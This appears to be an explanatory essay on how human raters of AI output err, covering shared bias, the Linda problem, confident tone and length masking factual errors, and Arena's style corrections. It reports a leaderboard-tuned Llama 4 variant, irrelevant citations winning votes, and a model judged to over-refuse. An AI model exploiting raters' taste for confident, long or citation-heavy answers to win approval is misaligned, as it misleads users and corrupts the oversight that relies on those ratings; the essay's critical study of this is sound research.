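# Human Bias in Judging AI Output, and How to Design Evaluation Tasks People Can Perform

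## What human raters do for AI, and why shared errors are worse than random ones

In human evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI), people judge what AI systems produce. These people, called raters, may be crowd workers, specialists such as doctors, or ordinary users. A rater may give a score from 1 to 5, answer yes or no, or make a preference judgement, which means choosing the better of two answers without having to give a reason. Developers and researchers use these ratings to compare models, train them, and check that they are safe.

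Comparison is the simplest of these uses. A researcher shows raters two models' summaries of the same article and counts how often they prefer each model's. According to *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), researchers still treat human judgement as the gold standard for long, open-ended text because automatic scores work poorly on it. Ordinary users also provide such judgements. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that companies that deploy AI agents often judge them by how many tasks they complete and how often users disapprove.

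Training turns ratings into something stronger than a scoreboard. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce output that people rate highly. People are too slow to rate every answer a model gives during training, so developers build a stand-in for them, the reward model. Raters first choose between pairs of answers to the same question. Developers then fit the reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a number r, so that the gap between two numbers predicts the choice. The usual formula is

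P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose 70% of raters prefer A. The fitted gap in r is then ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points in A's favour, whether those raters chose A because it was correct or because it sounded more confident. Developers then train the original model towards answers with high r, including answers no person has read, so the training also rewards any taste that raters share.

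Safety checking is the most demanding work for raters, because the output may be misleading. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write that oversight of AI today "bottoms out in human judgement". They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including factual questions, potentially dangerous plans by AI agents, and conversations in which a model might be lying. When three unaided raters voted on each item, the winning answer was right 62.5% of the time. The researchers deliberately picked tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, so the figure applies to the kind of case safety checks are meant for, not to everyday rating.

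### What averaging removes

When raters are unreliable, how much it helps to hire more of them depends on the kind of mistakes they make. A single rating can be modeled as the sum of three parts: the true quality of the answer, q; a bias, b, that every rater shares (systematic error); and a personal slip, e, that differs from rater to rater and averages zero (random error).

The average of n independent ratings is q + b plus the average slip. If one slip has a typical size (a standard deviation) of s, the average of n slips has a typical size of s/√n, so four raters halve the random error and a hundred cut it to a tenth. Averaging does not change the bias b, so the expected squared error of the average is b² + s²/n, and adding raters reduces only the second term.

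Suppose an answer deserves 5 out of 10, and raters make random errors of typically 2 points and share an upward bias of 1 point. A single rater's score will typically be off by about 2.2 points, the average of four raters by 1.4, and the average of a hundred by 1.0. Paying for more raters would barely reduce the error further, because averaging doesn't remove the shared bias. A larger panel also makes the wrong score look more certain. A hundred raters would give an average of about 6, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 points either way, which excludes the true score of 5.

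A bias that affects all scores equally doesn't distort comparisons between models. If raters score everything a point too high, the extra point cancels when a researcher subtracts one model's average from the other's. The comparison is distorted when the bias is tied to a feature that one model's answers have more of, such as a confident tone or tidy formatting, because part of the measured difference in quality then comes from raters' reactions to that feature.

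The same logic applies even more strongly to votes. Suppose each of 101 independent raters has a 60% chance of picking the right one of two answers. The expected number of correct votes is about 61, with a standard deviation of about 5. A majority needs only 51, which is two standard deviations lower, so the panel gets the question right about 98% of the time. If each rater has a 40% chance instead, the panel is right about 2% of the time. This is Condorcet's jury theorem. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) points out that it implies a majority vote can amplify weakly good judgements into strong ones and weakly bad judgements into worse ones. A panel of three changes accuracy much less, from 60% to 65% or from 40% to 35%.

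The 98% also assumes that raters make their mistakes independently, which they rarely do. Raters could still be right 60% of the time overall but have an 80% chance of being right on two thirds of the questions and only a 20% chance on the remaining third, where the wrong answer is the attractive one. A majority vote of 101 such raters would be right on nearly all the easier questions and wrong on nearly all the deceptive ones, for an overall accuracy of 67%. That is about 31 points lower than before, even though each rater is just as accurate, because their mistakes fall on the same items. A panel of only three such raters would already reach 63%.

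In data from Shi and colleagues, the errors of two AI models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, had a correlation of 0.60, while the errors of the human panels and a model had a correlation of 0.41. A perfect selector, which always took the right answer if either source had it, would score 74.9% with the two models and 78.1 to 79.1% with a model and the human panels. Nobody has such a selector, but the comparison shows that a second opinion can add more when it comes from a judge with different weaknesses.

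### Agreement and truth

Reliability, or inter-rater agreement, is the extent to which raters give the same answer. Validity is whether the rating measures what the researcher intends. Raters who share a bias agree with one another, so low validity is usually not visible in the data the way low reliability is.

Vague tasks damage reliability first. Ehud Reiter's *Human eval* (2024) collects cases from a workshop where researchers had tried to repeat earlier evaluations. In one, a system had defined the geological term "etchplain" with the words "see etchplain". Raters disagreed about whether this useless definition was fluent, because nobody had told them what fluency covered. In another, raters counted redundant phrases and reached totals far from those of the original study, partly because one repeated phrase can be counted as one, two or three redundancies. Reiter recommends trying the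 task on a few people before paying a crowd to do it, and clarifying it until they understand it the same way.

That corrects a misunderstanding, but it does less about the shortcuts that attentive, well-briefed people take. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that applies the psychology of judgement to rating language models, describes these shortcuts. Some of the errors it describes are random. In one experiment on recommender systems, 65% of users changed their rating when they rated the same item again after a short interval, and ratings in the middle of the scale vary most. Asking again and averaging the answers helps with this.

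Other effects bias ratings in a consistent direction. People take ease of reading as a sign of truth, so they credit fluent text with accuracy they haven't checked. This is an example of the halo effect, in which a general impression influences judgements of particular qualities. People also anchor on what they see first, so Elangovan and colleagues recommend shuffling the order in which two models' answers appear. They may even prefer what serves them worse. In a study of menu design, participants preferred a two-level menu, although they worked faster and made fewer errors with a one-level menu. Their preference was a valid measure of liking but a poor measure of usefulness. Medical research can also confuse impressions with quality. Of 19 papers that Elangovan and colleagues sampled from leading medical journals, 9 used agree-or-disagree scales, which record impressions, to assess the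 factual correctness and completeness of AI output.

Agreement statistics cannot show whether raters' impressions are right. Agreement also depends on the question, since "How good is this story?" will always produce less of it than "Is 99 the largest two-digit number?" Chance-corrected measures can fall sharply because of a few disagreements about rare labels, even when raw agreement hardly changes. Elangovan and colleagues still recommend measuring agreement because low agreement can reveal bad instructions. High agreement is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems. Shi and colleagues tested how well agreement within a panel separates correct answers from wrong ones, and it scored 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

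### Finding the questions people can answer

If adding raters cannot remove a shared bias, the alternative is to change their task. Irving and Askell argued for this in 2019, when RLHF had worked on video games and simple robotics but language models were still crude. They reasoned that human values are too complicated to write down as rules, so developers will ask people many questions about which outcomes are better and train a system on the answers. The result depends on the quality of those answers, and they gave four reasons why a direct answer can be wrong.

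People have cognitive and ethical biases, and their quick answers tend to reflect intuition more than deliberate thought. They also lack knowledge. Deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice may require both medicine and law, and some questions call for more kinds of expertise than any one person has. People's capacity is limited too, and nobody can work out the best possible transit system in the time a rating task allows. Finally, what counts as "correct" can depend on a community's norms, as it does when people judge how much someone should return to a person who trusted them with money. An experimenter can capture those norms with one wording of the question and miss them with another.

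Each of these limits is common to people in general or to whole groups, so raters will tend to make the same errors. Irving and Askell added that training makes these errors harder to spot. A system trained on human answers might have no standard of truth apart from what people call the best answer, and could produce plausible but wrong statements without anyone intending to deceive.

They proposed a programme of experiments, many of which needed no AI, since people could play the part of the machine. They wanted to learn how good people are as judges by default, whether some are reliably better, whether training helps, and whether groups do better than individuals. They also proposed finding out which kinds of question people answer well and switching to those, which applies directly to the design of rating tasks. They worked the programme out for debate, a method in which two AI systems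 argue and a person picks the winner. They focused on one method so they could go into depth, and argued that the alternatives also require studying how people behave.

Calling an answer biased assumes that a better one exists. For questions of value, Irving and Askell defined the better answer as what the person would say with full knowledge, unlimited time and no biases. They conceded that this may not be well defined and, quoting the economist Robert Sugden, warned against picturing a person as a rational being inside an "error-prone psychological shell". The problem is slight when raters judge whether a drug trial found a benefit, but serious when they judge whether a joke is cruel.

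The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has since taken up the programme and set this difficulty aside by narrowing the problem to AI output whose quality is knowable in principle, even if nobody can see it at once. Its *Cognitive Science* research agenda calls the problem "systematic human error". The model has more information about the task than the raters do. The raters express preferences, and developers train the model on the result. The raters may also say how confident they are, and may have help from AI systems that are also weaker than the model. The problem is how developers can get good output from the model despite the raters' errors.

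UK AISI lists several possible remedies as open questions: weighting each rating by the rater's confidence, pooling several raters, letting them discuss before they rate, giving them more time, letting them question the model, and giving them AI assistance. Pooling reduces random error, as the arithmetic above shows. Weighting by confidence reduces shared error only if people feel less sure when they are wrong. Discussion helps only if someone has the better argument and the others recognise it. The other three give raters more to work with, and UK AISI's example shows why that may be necessary. A person who reads a program written by an AI often cannot tell whether it will run, and ten more readers would have the same difficulty.

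Members of the institute have since identified a wider range of problems. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including Irving (2026), list five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased judgement that shifts with context, differing and conflicting values, limited attention, limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and a lack of the expertise to verify answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "fuzzy tasks" for tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. On such tasks, a rater's approval is poor evidence that the work is correct.

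### The Linda problem: one question in several wordings

Irving and Askell's example of a more reliable wording was to ask about probabilities as frequencies. The example comes from one of the longest disputes in the psychology of judgement, which shows how much wording can affect people's answers and how hard it is to explain why.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described to people a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and marched against nuclear power. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second description cannot be more probable than the first, yet 85% of 142 undergraduates chose it. Tversky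 and Kahneman called the error of judging "A and B" more probable than A alone the conjunction fallacy. They explained that people judge how well each description fits Linda, and adding feminism improves the fit.

They then tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to make people see the rule.

| How Tversky and Kahneman put the question | Who answered | Share who broke the rule |
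|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable of the two statements | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate the probability of each on a nine-point scale | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Rate each, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate each on the nine-point scale | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

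The top row suggests that raters can agree often and still be wrong. Two students picked at random from that group would agree about three times in four, which many evaluators would accept as decent reliability, but mostly on the wrong answer. A majority vote among three of them would be right about 6% of the time. Experts made the same error. Physicians who ranked a patient's likely symptoms broke the rule in 91% of cases on average. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 58 undergraduates the correct argument beside the argument from resemblance, 65% found the wrong one more convincing, which is a reason to doubt that discussion will correct raters.

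In a frequency version of the question, people estimate how many of 100 women who fit Linda's description are bank tellers, and how many are both bank tellers and active feminists. People make far fewer errors on this version. Tversky and Kahneman first described this effect and attributed it to what they called extensional cues. A concrete group of 100 makes it easier to see that the feminist bank tellers are part of the larger group of bank tellers.

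Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argued that most people had not committed a fallacy. "Probable" has many meanings in ordinary speech, including "plausible" and "credible". Listeners expect speakers to say relevant things, and the description of Linda is irrelevant if the question is purely mathematical, since the conjunction rule holds for any description. So people sensibly conclude that the experimenter wants to know which story is more plausible. To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, then asked them to explain "probability" to an imaginary participant who was not a native speaker. Fifteen broke the rule, and 12 of those 15 offered no mathematical paraphrase. Only 7 of the 39 paraphrases produced were mathematical. On this account, frequency questions work because "how many" has fewer meanings than "how probable".

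Eighteen people is a small sample, and those who paraphrased the word after answering may have been justifying their answers. Tversky and Kahneman also had evidence that the word "probability" cannot fully explain the error. In instructions that did not use the word, they asked students to bet on sequences of rolls of a die with four green faces and two red. One sequence was the same as another but with an extra green roll in front, so it could come up only if the shorter one did too. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% bet on the longer one, because it contained more green and looked more like the die.

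The two camps then tried to settle the matter through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree on the tests in advance and an arbiter helps to conduct them (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*). Hertwig held that frequency formats eliminate the error. He argued that Kahneman had still found it because some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as the bank tellers plus the feminists, a larger group. Hertwig proposed the phrases "and are" and "who are" to remove the ambiguity, and Kahneman disagreed about what effect they would have. The wording affected how often people made the error, but the argument continued.

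Twenty years later, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated part of the experiment with 1,032 participants and a plan registered in advance. Participants still made the error about Linda when the question was put in frequency form, and the clearer phrase "and are" did not eliminate it. For a second character, James, the study found no conjunction error. FORRT's atlas of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*

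Phrasing questions as frequencies therefore helps by an uncertain amount that varies by item. Whether people reason badly or read the question differently matters less to someone designing rating tasks than it did to the psychologists who argued over it. Either way, the recorded answers are not a valid measure of mathematical probability, and the failure could be detected only because the question had a known correct answer. The explanation does matter for fixing the task. If people misread a word, the designer can choose a better one, but if they are drawn to judge by resemblance, the designer may need a different task altogether.

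### How researchers run human evaluation

Few studies of AI output take precautions on this scale. Mei and colleagues started with 9,172 papers published between 2023 and 2025 at the main language technology conferences and narrowed them to those that used human raters to evaluate longer generated text. They read 284 in full, all from 2024 and 2025, and checked each for 20 details that another researcher would need to repeat or interpret the evaluation. They gave credit for even a brief mention, and the median paper reported 7 of the 20.

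Nearly all papers (98%) name the quality that people rated. Only about half include the guidelines raters used to judge it, so readers of the rest cannot know whether "fluency" or "accuracy" meant the same thing to every rater. Some researchers may have written good guidelines and left them out of the paper. Only 22% of papers describe any procedure for ensuring the quality of the ratings, such as training or a pilot, and 6% describe filtering out careless responses.

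The panels are small, with a median of three raters among the 77% of papers that give the number. Three raters cut random error by about 42%, and a majority vote among them raises accuracy from 60% to 65%. The median sample, where papers report it, is 170 items. In a head-to-head comparison with 170 independent verdicts, chance alone can move a win rate by about 7.5 percentage points either way, so a model that wins 55% of the time can't be distinguished from one that wins half. A researcher needs about 780 verdicts for an 80% chance of detecting that lead. Mei and colleagues found no paper that used a power analysis, which is this calculation made before the study begins, to set its sample size, and only 9% report statistical measures for their results.

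So the typical study collects too few ratings to deal with random error. The main check for other errors is inter-rater agreement, which 46% of papers report, but it cannot reveal a bias that raters share. Raters' backgrounds might help identify shared biases, since people with the same training tend to miss the same things. But 29% of papers give no background on their raters, and among those that do, 31% used students and 13% used the papers' own authors.

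Researchers also use human ratings to check language models that act as judges, by comparing the models' ratings with people's. Half of the papers that Mei and colleagues read also use such judges. At EMNLP, a large conference, the share of papers that had people and models rate the same qualities went from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in how such papers document their human ratings. If three raters all mistake fluency for accuracy, an AI judge that makes the same mistake will agree with them closely, and researchers will take that agreement as evidence that the judge works.

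## How confident wording and formatting sway raters

A rater can see at a glance whether a text is grammatical, confident, long and neatly laid out, but checking whether it is true takes more work. Judging by appearance did less harm when language models wrote clumsily, because a badly written answer often came from a system that was weak in other ways too. It became unreliable once models could write false sentences as smoothly as true ones.

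In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) showed crowd workers five passages each and asked whether a person or a machine had written each one. Each worker saw only stories, only local news articles or only recipes. The machine passages came from GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, or its much larger 2020 successor, GPT-3. The 780 raters identified the source correctly 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% with GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%. They felt about as sure of their answers with GPT-3 as with GPT-2.

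The researchers then sorted 150 of the explanations that raters gave for their judgments of GPT-3 and human passages. About 47% of the reasons concerned form and 25% concerned content, while the rest were beliefs about what machines can write. Spelling, grammar and punctuation came up most often, in 45 of the 150 comments, although GPT-3 rarely made such mistakes. One rater wrote that AI usually has "terrible" grammar. Raters also disagreed about what the same feature meant, with some taking a spelling error as a sign of a human author and others as a sign of a machine.

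Brief training helped little, and raters still mostly guessed. Clark and colleagues recruited 1,170 new raters and gave each one of three short lessons before the GPT-3 task. Written advice to look for repetition and factual errors instead of grammar produced 52% accuracy. Practice on three passages, with the answer and an explanation after each, produced 55%, and practice on pairs of human and machine passages produced 53%. Only the 55% was a statistically significant improvement, and it was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. The practice passages did lead raters to pay more attention to content, which doubled its share of the reasons they gave to 50%.

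Guessing who wrote a passage differs from judging its quality, and a machine passage that readers take for human may simply be good. The list of cues is the more useful finding for evaluation, and it still holds. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 trained writers and three newer language models imitate 50 acclaimed authors. Expert judges preferred the human version in 82.7% of comparisons when the models worked only from instructions and examples. After the researchers trained the models further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI version 62% of the time. The 131 lay judges preferred the AI writing in both conditions, mostly citing flow, organisation and clarity.

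### What a confident tone hides

To test whether such cues distort judgements of fact, a researcher has to vary the tone and know the true number of errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) did both in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, using models from 2023.

The researchers first asked what goes into an overall score. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from four models and from human writers. One group of crowd raters answered ten yes-or-no questions about each text. They judged whether it was harmful, ungrammatical, repetitive, irrelevant or wrongly formatted, and whether it refused a reasonable request or claimed abilities that a chatbot lacks. They also judged whether it contained a factual error, misrepresented the material in the request or contradicted itself. A different group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they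 liked.

A regression then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. A refusal lowered it by 0.95 points and a formatting error by 0.76, but a factual error lowered it by only 0.35 and a misrepresentation of the request by 0.21. Part of this gap may come from measurement error, because raters agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), and a regression underestimates the effect of anything raters record unreliably. Even so, a high overall score is weak evidence that an answer is true.

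Asking about each error separately did not fully solve the problem. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes paired a proper answer with one that the same model had written for a different request. Raters gave the misplaced answer the lower score more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also marked it more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, even though neither fault depends on the request. Apparently, once they had decided that the answer was bad, they found more faults in it, which is an example of the halo effect.

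In their main experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of answers from five models by adding a hidden instruction to each request. They told the model to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to sound cautious and uncertain, to use simple words as if for a child, or to use technical language as if from an expert. Raters saw only the answers, 1,500 in all, and a separate group confirmed that the instructions had changed the tone as intended. The raters who looked for errors were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

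Telling a model to sound confident might also change how often it is wrong, so the researchers estimated the true error rate by checking 300 answers themselves for each type of error. They left refusals out of the comparison because the cautious instruction had raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

| Instruction to the model | Answers with a factual error, according to the crowd | According to the researchers | Crowd's figure as a share of the researchers' |
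|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious tone | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Assertive tone | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

The last column gives a rough upper limit on the share of faulty answers the crowd caught, since some of the answers it marked may have been correct. Raters may have caught more than half of the faulty answers when the tone was cautious, but at most about one in eleven when it was assertive. Of the three tones, the crowd found the fewest errors in assertive answers and the most in cautious ones, while the researchers found the reverse. Misrepresentations of the request followed a similar pattern. The crowd found them in 8.5% of cautious answers and 2.6% of assertive ones, while the researchers found them in 14.6% and 19.3%.

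The researchers' figures are uncertain because dividing 300 answers among five instructions leaves only about 60 for each. A figure such as 24.6% could be off by around 11 points, so it is somewhat uncertain whether assertive answers contained more errors than cautious ones. There is little doubt, however, that the crowd missed most of the errors in assertive answers, because the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large to explain this way.

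Majority voting may account for some of the missed errors. In the first experiment, Hosking and colleagues combined four raters' answers by majority and counted a tie as half, and they used a similar procedure in the second. If each rater independently has a 20% chance of noticing an error, this method detects only about 10% of errors. As Condorcet's theorem predicts, majority voting lowers the detection rate when each rater is more likely to miss an error than notice it. Voting can therefore exaggerate a difference between tones, but only if the individual raters' answers already differ by tone.

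Tone affected overall scores too. Answers without a special instruction averaged 3.75 out of 5, assertive answers 3.84 and cautious ones 2.95, so raters penalized hedging much more than they rewarded extra confidence. Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 across all answers. The correlation alone doesn't establish that assertiveness raised the scores, since people may also find an answer more assertive when they already think it is good. Either way, training a model on such scores would tend to reward a confident tone.

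Having raters look for errors before they give an overall score helps somewhat. Raters who had just gone through the list of errors gave overall scores that followed the errors more closely than the scores of people who had never seen the list, because looking for faults first changes what a person means by "good".

### Length against truth

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) directly compared the effects of length and accuracy. The researchers had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, write twelve versions of the answer to each of 40 general-knowledge questions. Some versions were correct, some contained minor or major factual errors, and some imitated the spelling or grammar of a person learning English. Each kind came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. The researchers edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 had failed to make the requested mistakes. The major errors were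 obvious. For example, one answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and the art of "Floga", a mixture of yoga and flute-playing.

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, 377 workers chose the better of two answers or called a tie. Another 20 raters, each with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200 pairs. The researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A 100-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 64%, counting a tie as half a win.

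| Version of the answer | Crowd rating | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| About three major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| About three major factual errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 |

The crowd rated long answers full of major errors 55 points above short correct ones. With that gap, the flawed answer would be expected to score about 58% against the correct one, compared with about 31% under the experts' ratings.

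Wu and Aji combined each kind of error with both lengths, so the table also shows how much each fault lowered an answer's rating. With the crowd, halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points, while adding major errors to a long one lowered it by only 66. With the experts, the drops were 133 points for halving the length and 270 for adding the errors. The experts valued length about as much as the crowd did but gave far more weight to the facts. Their ratings are based on few comparisons, as few as 28 for some versions, so only the large gaps mean much.

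The crowd workers were careless because the task let them submit a choice after only 20 seconds, which is less time than most people need to read two 100-word answers, let alone check them. They also preferred longer answers partly because level of detail was one of the criteria they had to consider.

Wu and Aji then asked for separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language. This made GPT-4 a better judge of the same answers, but it did not improve the crowd workers' judgements. On accuracy alone, crowd workers gave short correct answers 963 points and short answers with major errors 955, so they barely distinguished between the two. Rating accuracy separately doesn't give people the time, knowledge or motive to check the answers.

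### How votes become a ranking

These experiments used answers that researchers had altered on purpose. Chatbot Arena, a public website later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, provides evidence from people asking their own questions. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), it grew out of LMSYS, a collaboration between several universities, and developers treat it as an important test. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. By February 2026, Arena had more than five million votes.

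The site turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which developers also use to fit a reward model to raters' choices. Here it gives each AI model m a single strength, β(m), instead of scoring every answer separately. A logistic regression finds the strengths that best predict all the votes. If A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, the fitted gap between their strengths is about ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Because each model is compared with many others, the regression can rank two models that have rarely been compared directly.

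Comparing answers side by side helps protect this ranking when voters as a group become stricter. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million Arena votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that did not change during that period. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that visitors judged often in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters became harsher over time, and new voters arrived with higher standards. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, where the data is densest.

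Voters' standards had risen equally for both answers, so the change cancelled out in the comparison. The change does affect absolute ratings, so a rating of "acceptable" from 2023 doesn't mean the same as one from 2024. Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift by estimating it from votes on other unchanged models, which cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

A taste for long or well-formatted answers doesn't cancel in this way, because some models write more of them than others. In August 2024 visitors to the Arena were asking why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked so high and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked so low. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the site's researchers answered by adding style to the regression:

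P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β(A) − β(B) + γz)))

The variable z measures how much more of some feature A's answer has than B's, and γ is the weight that voters appear to give it. For length, z starts as the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, so a gap of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS put this on a common scale with counts of headings, bold passages and lists, and estimated all the weights together with the models' strengths.

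In the regression, length had a weight of 0.249, while lists, headings and bold text had weights of 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. An answer one unit longer on the common scale would therefore win 56% of the time against an otherwise equal answer. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time with answers that are one unit longer. That win rate is equivalent to a gap of 0.41 in log-odds. Length accounts for 0.25 of the gap, which leaves 0.16 for A's strength, so A would win 54% of contests between answers of equal length.

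The correction changed the ranking considerably.

| Model | Rank with no correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Three models that had tied for sixth place ended up fourteen places apart. The leader stayed first, so style did not explain the whole ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second place to a tie for first on difficult requests alone.

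Length and formatting are hard to tell apart, since long answers tend to contain more lists. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. The correction also covered only the features that the researchers had counted. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* reviewed individual contests and noted GPT-4o-mini's distinctive lists and line breaks, but also that Claude refused slightly too many requests. The correction did not count refusals, so their effect would remain in Claude's estimated strength. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added the number of emoji and how positive the answer sounds.

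### Citations, emoji and votes

Citations are a more serious concern than formatting, because they suggest that a claim can be checked. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes on models that search the web and cite pages. The same kind of regression gave positive weights for length (0.334) and number of citations (0.209).

They then took about 800 conversations and used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. One more unit of either would raise an even chance of winning to about 57%, so voters seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

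This is a correlation, and "irrelevant" is a broad category. Some of those citations led to pages that were loosely related or didn't quite state the conclusion the model drew from them, and a reader might still find these useful. Voters also cared which sources an answer cited. They tended to vote against answers that cited Wikipedia, and when Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers, they found broad articles that didn't address the question and old information in reply to questions about current events. Length mattered only about half as much when people wanted a simple fact. A person who asks who won last night's match can tell when the answer is out of date, but has to open the link to discover that it doesn't support the sentence.

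Developers can use such preferences to climb the ranking. In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models, and a version called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" took second place on the Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users found the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled replies of the Arena version. The site released more than 2,000 of the contests, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

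The Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and the Arena changed its rules (statement reproduced by Willison, 2025). Meta had labelled the version experimental, and its reply, quoted by AI News, described a chat-optimised variant that "also performs well" on the Arena. The public version came 32nd when the Arena tested it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

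The thirty-place gap between the two versions of the model doesn't isolate the effect of style. Meta may have changed more than the tone, and where many models have similar scores, a model that loses a moderate number of votes can fall many places. The episode is better evidence about incentives. A developer who wanted votes tuned a model for conversation, and visitors ranked it far above the version the public could download.

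### When is a preference for style a bias?

Style is also part of what makes an answer good. Numbered steps help a cook follow a recipe, and a clear explanation teaches more than a muddled one with the same facts. The lay readers who liked AI fiction for its flow were not mistaken. If a company wants to know which chatbot people will enjoy using, correcting the votes for style would remove part of what it wants to measure.

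When two answers make the same claims in different words, a rater may reasonably find one more pleasant, but should rate one as more accurate only if the wording carries information about whether the claims are true.

Confident wording is sometimes evidence that an answer is right. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right, and it sounds confident in 90% of the right answers but only 50% of the wrong ones. A confident answer is then right about 88% of the time (0.72 out of 0.82), so a rater has good reason to trust it more. But if the model sounds confident in 90% of both its right and wrong answers, a confident answer is right 80% of the time, the same as any other, and trusting it more is a bias.

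Hosking and colleagues created something close to this second situation when they told models to sound sure regardless of whether their answers were right. Their result shows that raters keep trusting a confident tone after it stops being informative, but not that tone never carries information. Complex language may even have been a useful signal in their data. The researchers found errors in 18.6% of complex answers and 25.0% of simple ones, though the difference could be chance in samples of this size. The crowd reported errors at nearly the same rate in both.

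A regression on style cannot show whether voters prefer length itself or the useful content that makes answers longer. Suppose voters care only about how many useful steps an answer explains, and each step takes 50 words. Longer answers will win more often, and the regression will give length a positive weight although no voter cares about length. If voters instead ignored the steps and simply liked long answers, the votes and word counts could be the same, and the regression would then give length the same weight. Correcting for length would remove a bias in the second case, but in the first it would take away credit that thorough models had earned.

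LMSYS acknowledged this problem, giving the example of a model that answers a reasoning question step by step, which makes the answer both longer and better. Arena's *Sentiment Control* acknowledges the same problem with tone, since answers that are better for other reasons may also be more positive. The correction can also be too small, because any unmeasured habit that wins votes, such as sounding certain, still counts towards a model's strength. And a single weight for length averages over all requests, but the votes on web search suggest that length matters much less for simple factual questions than for others.

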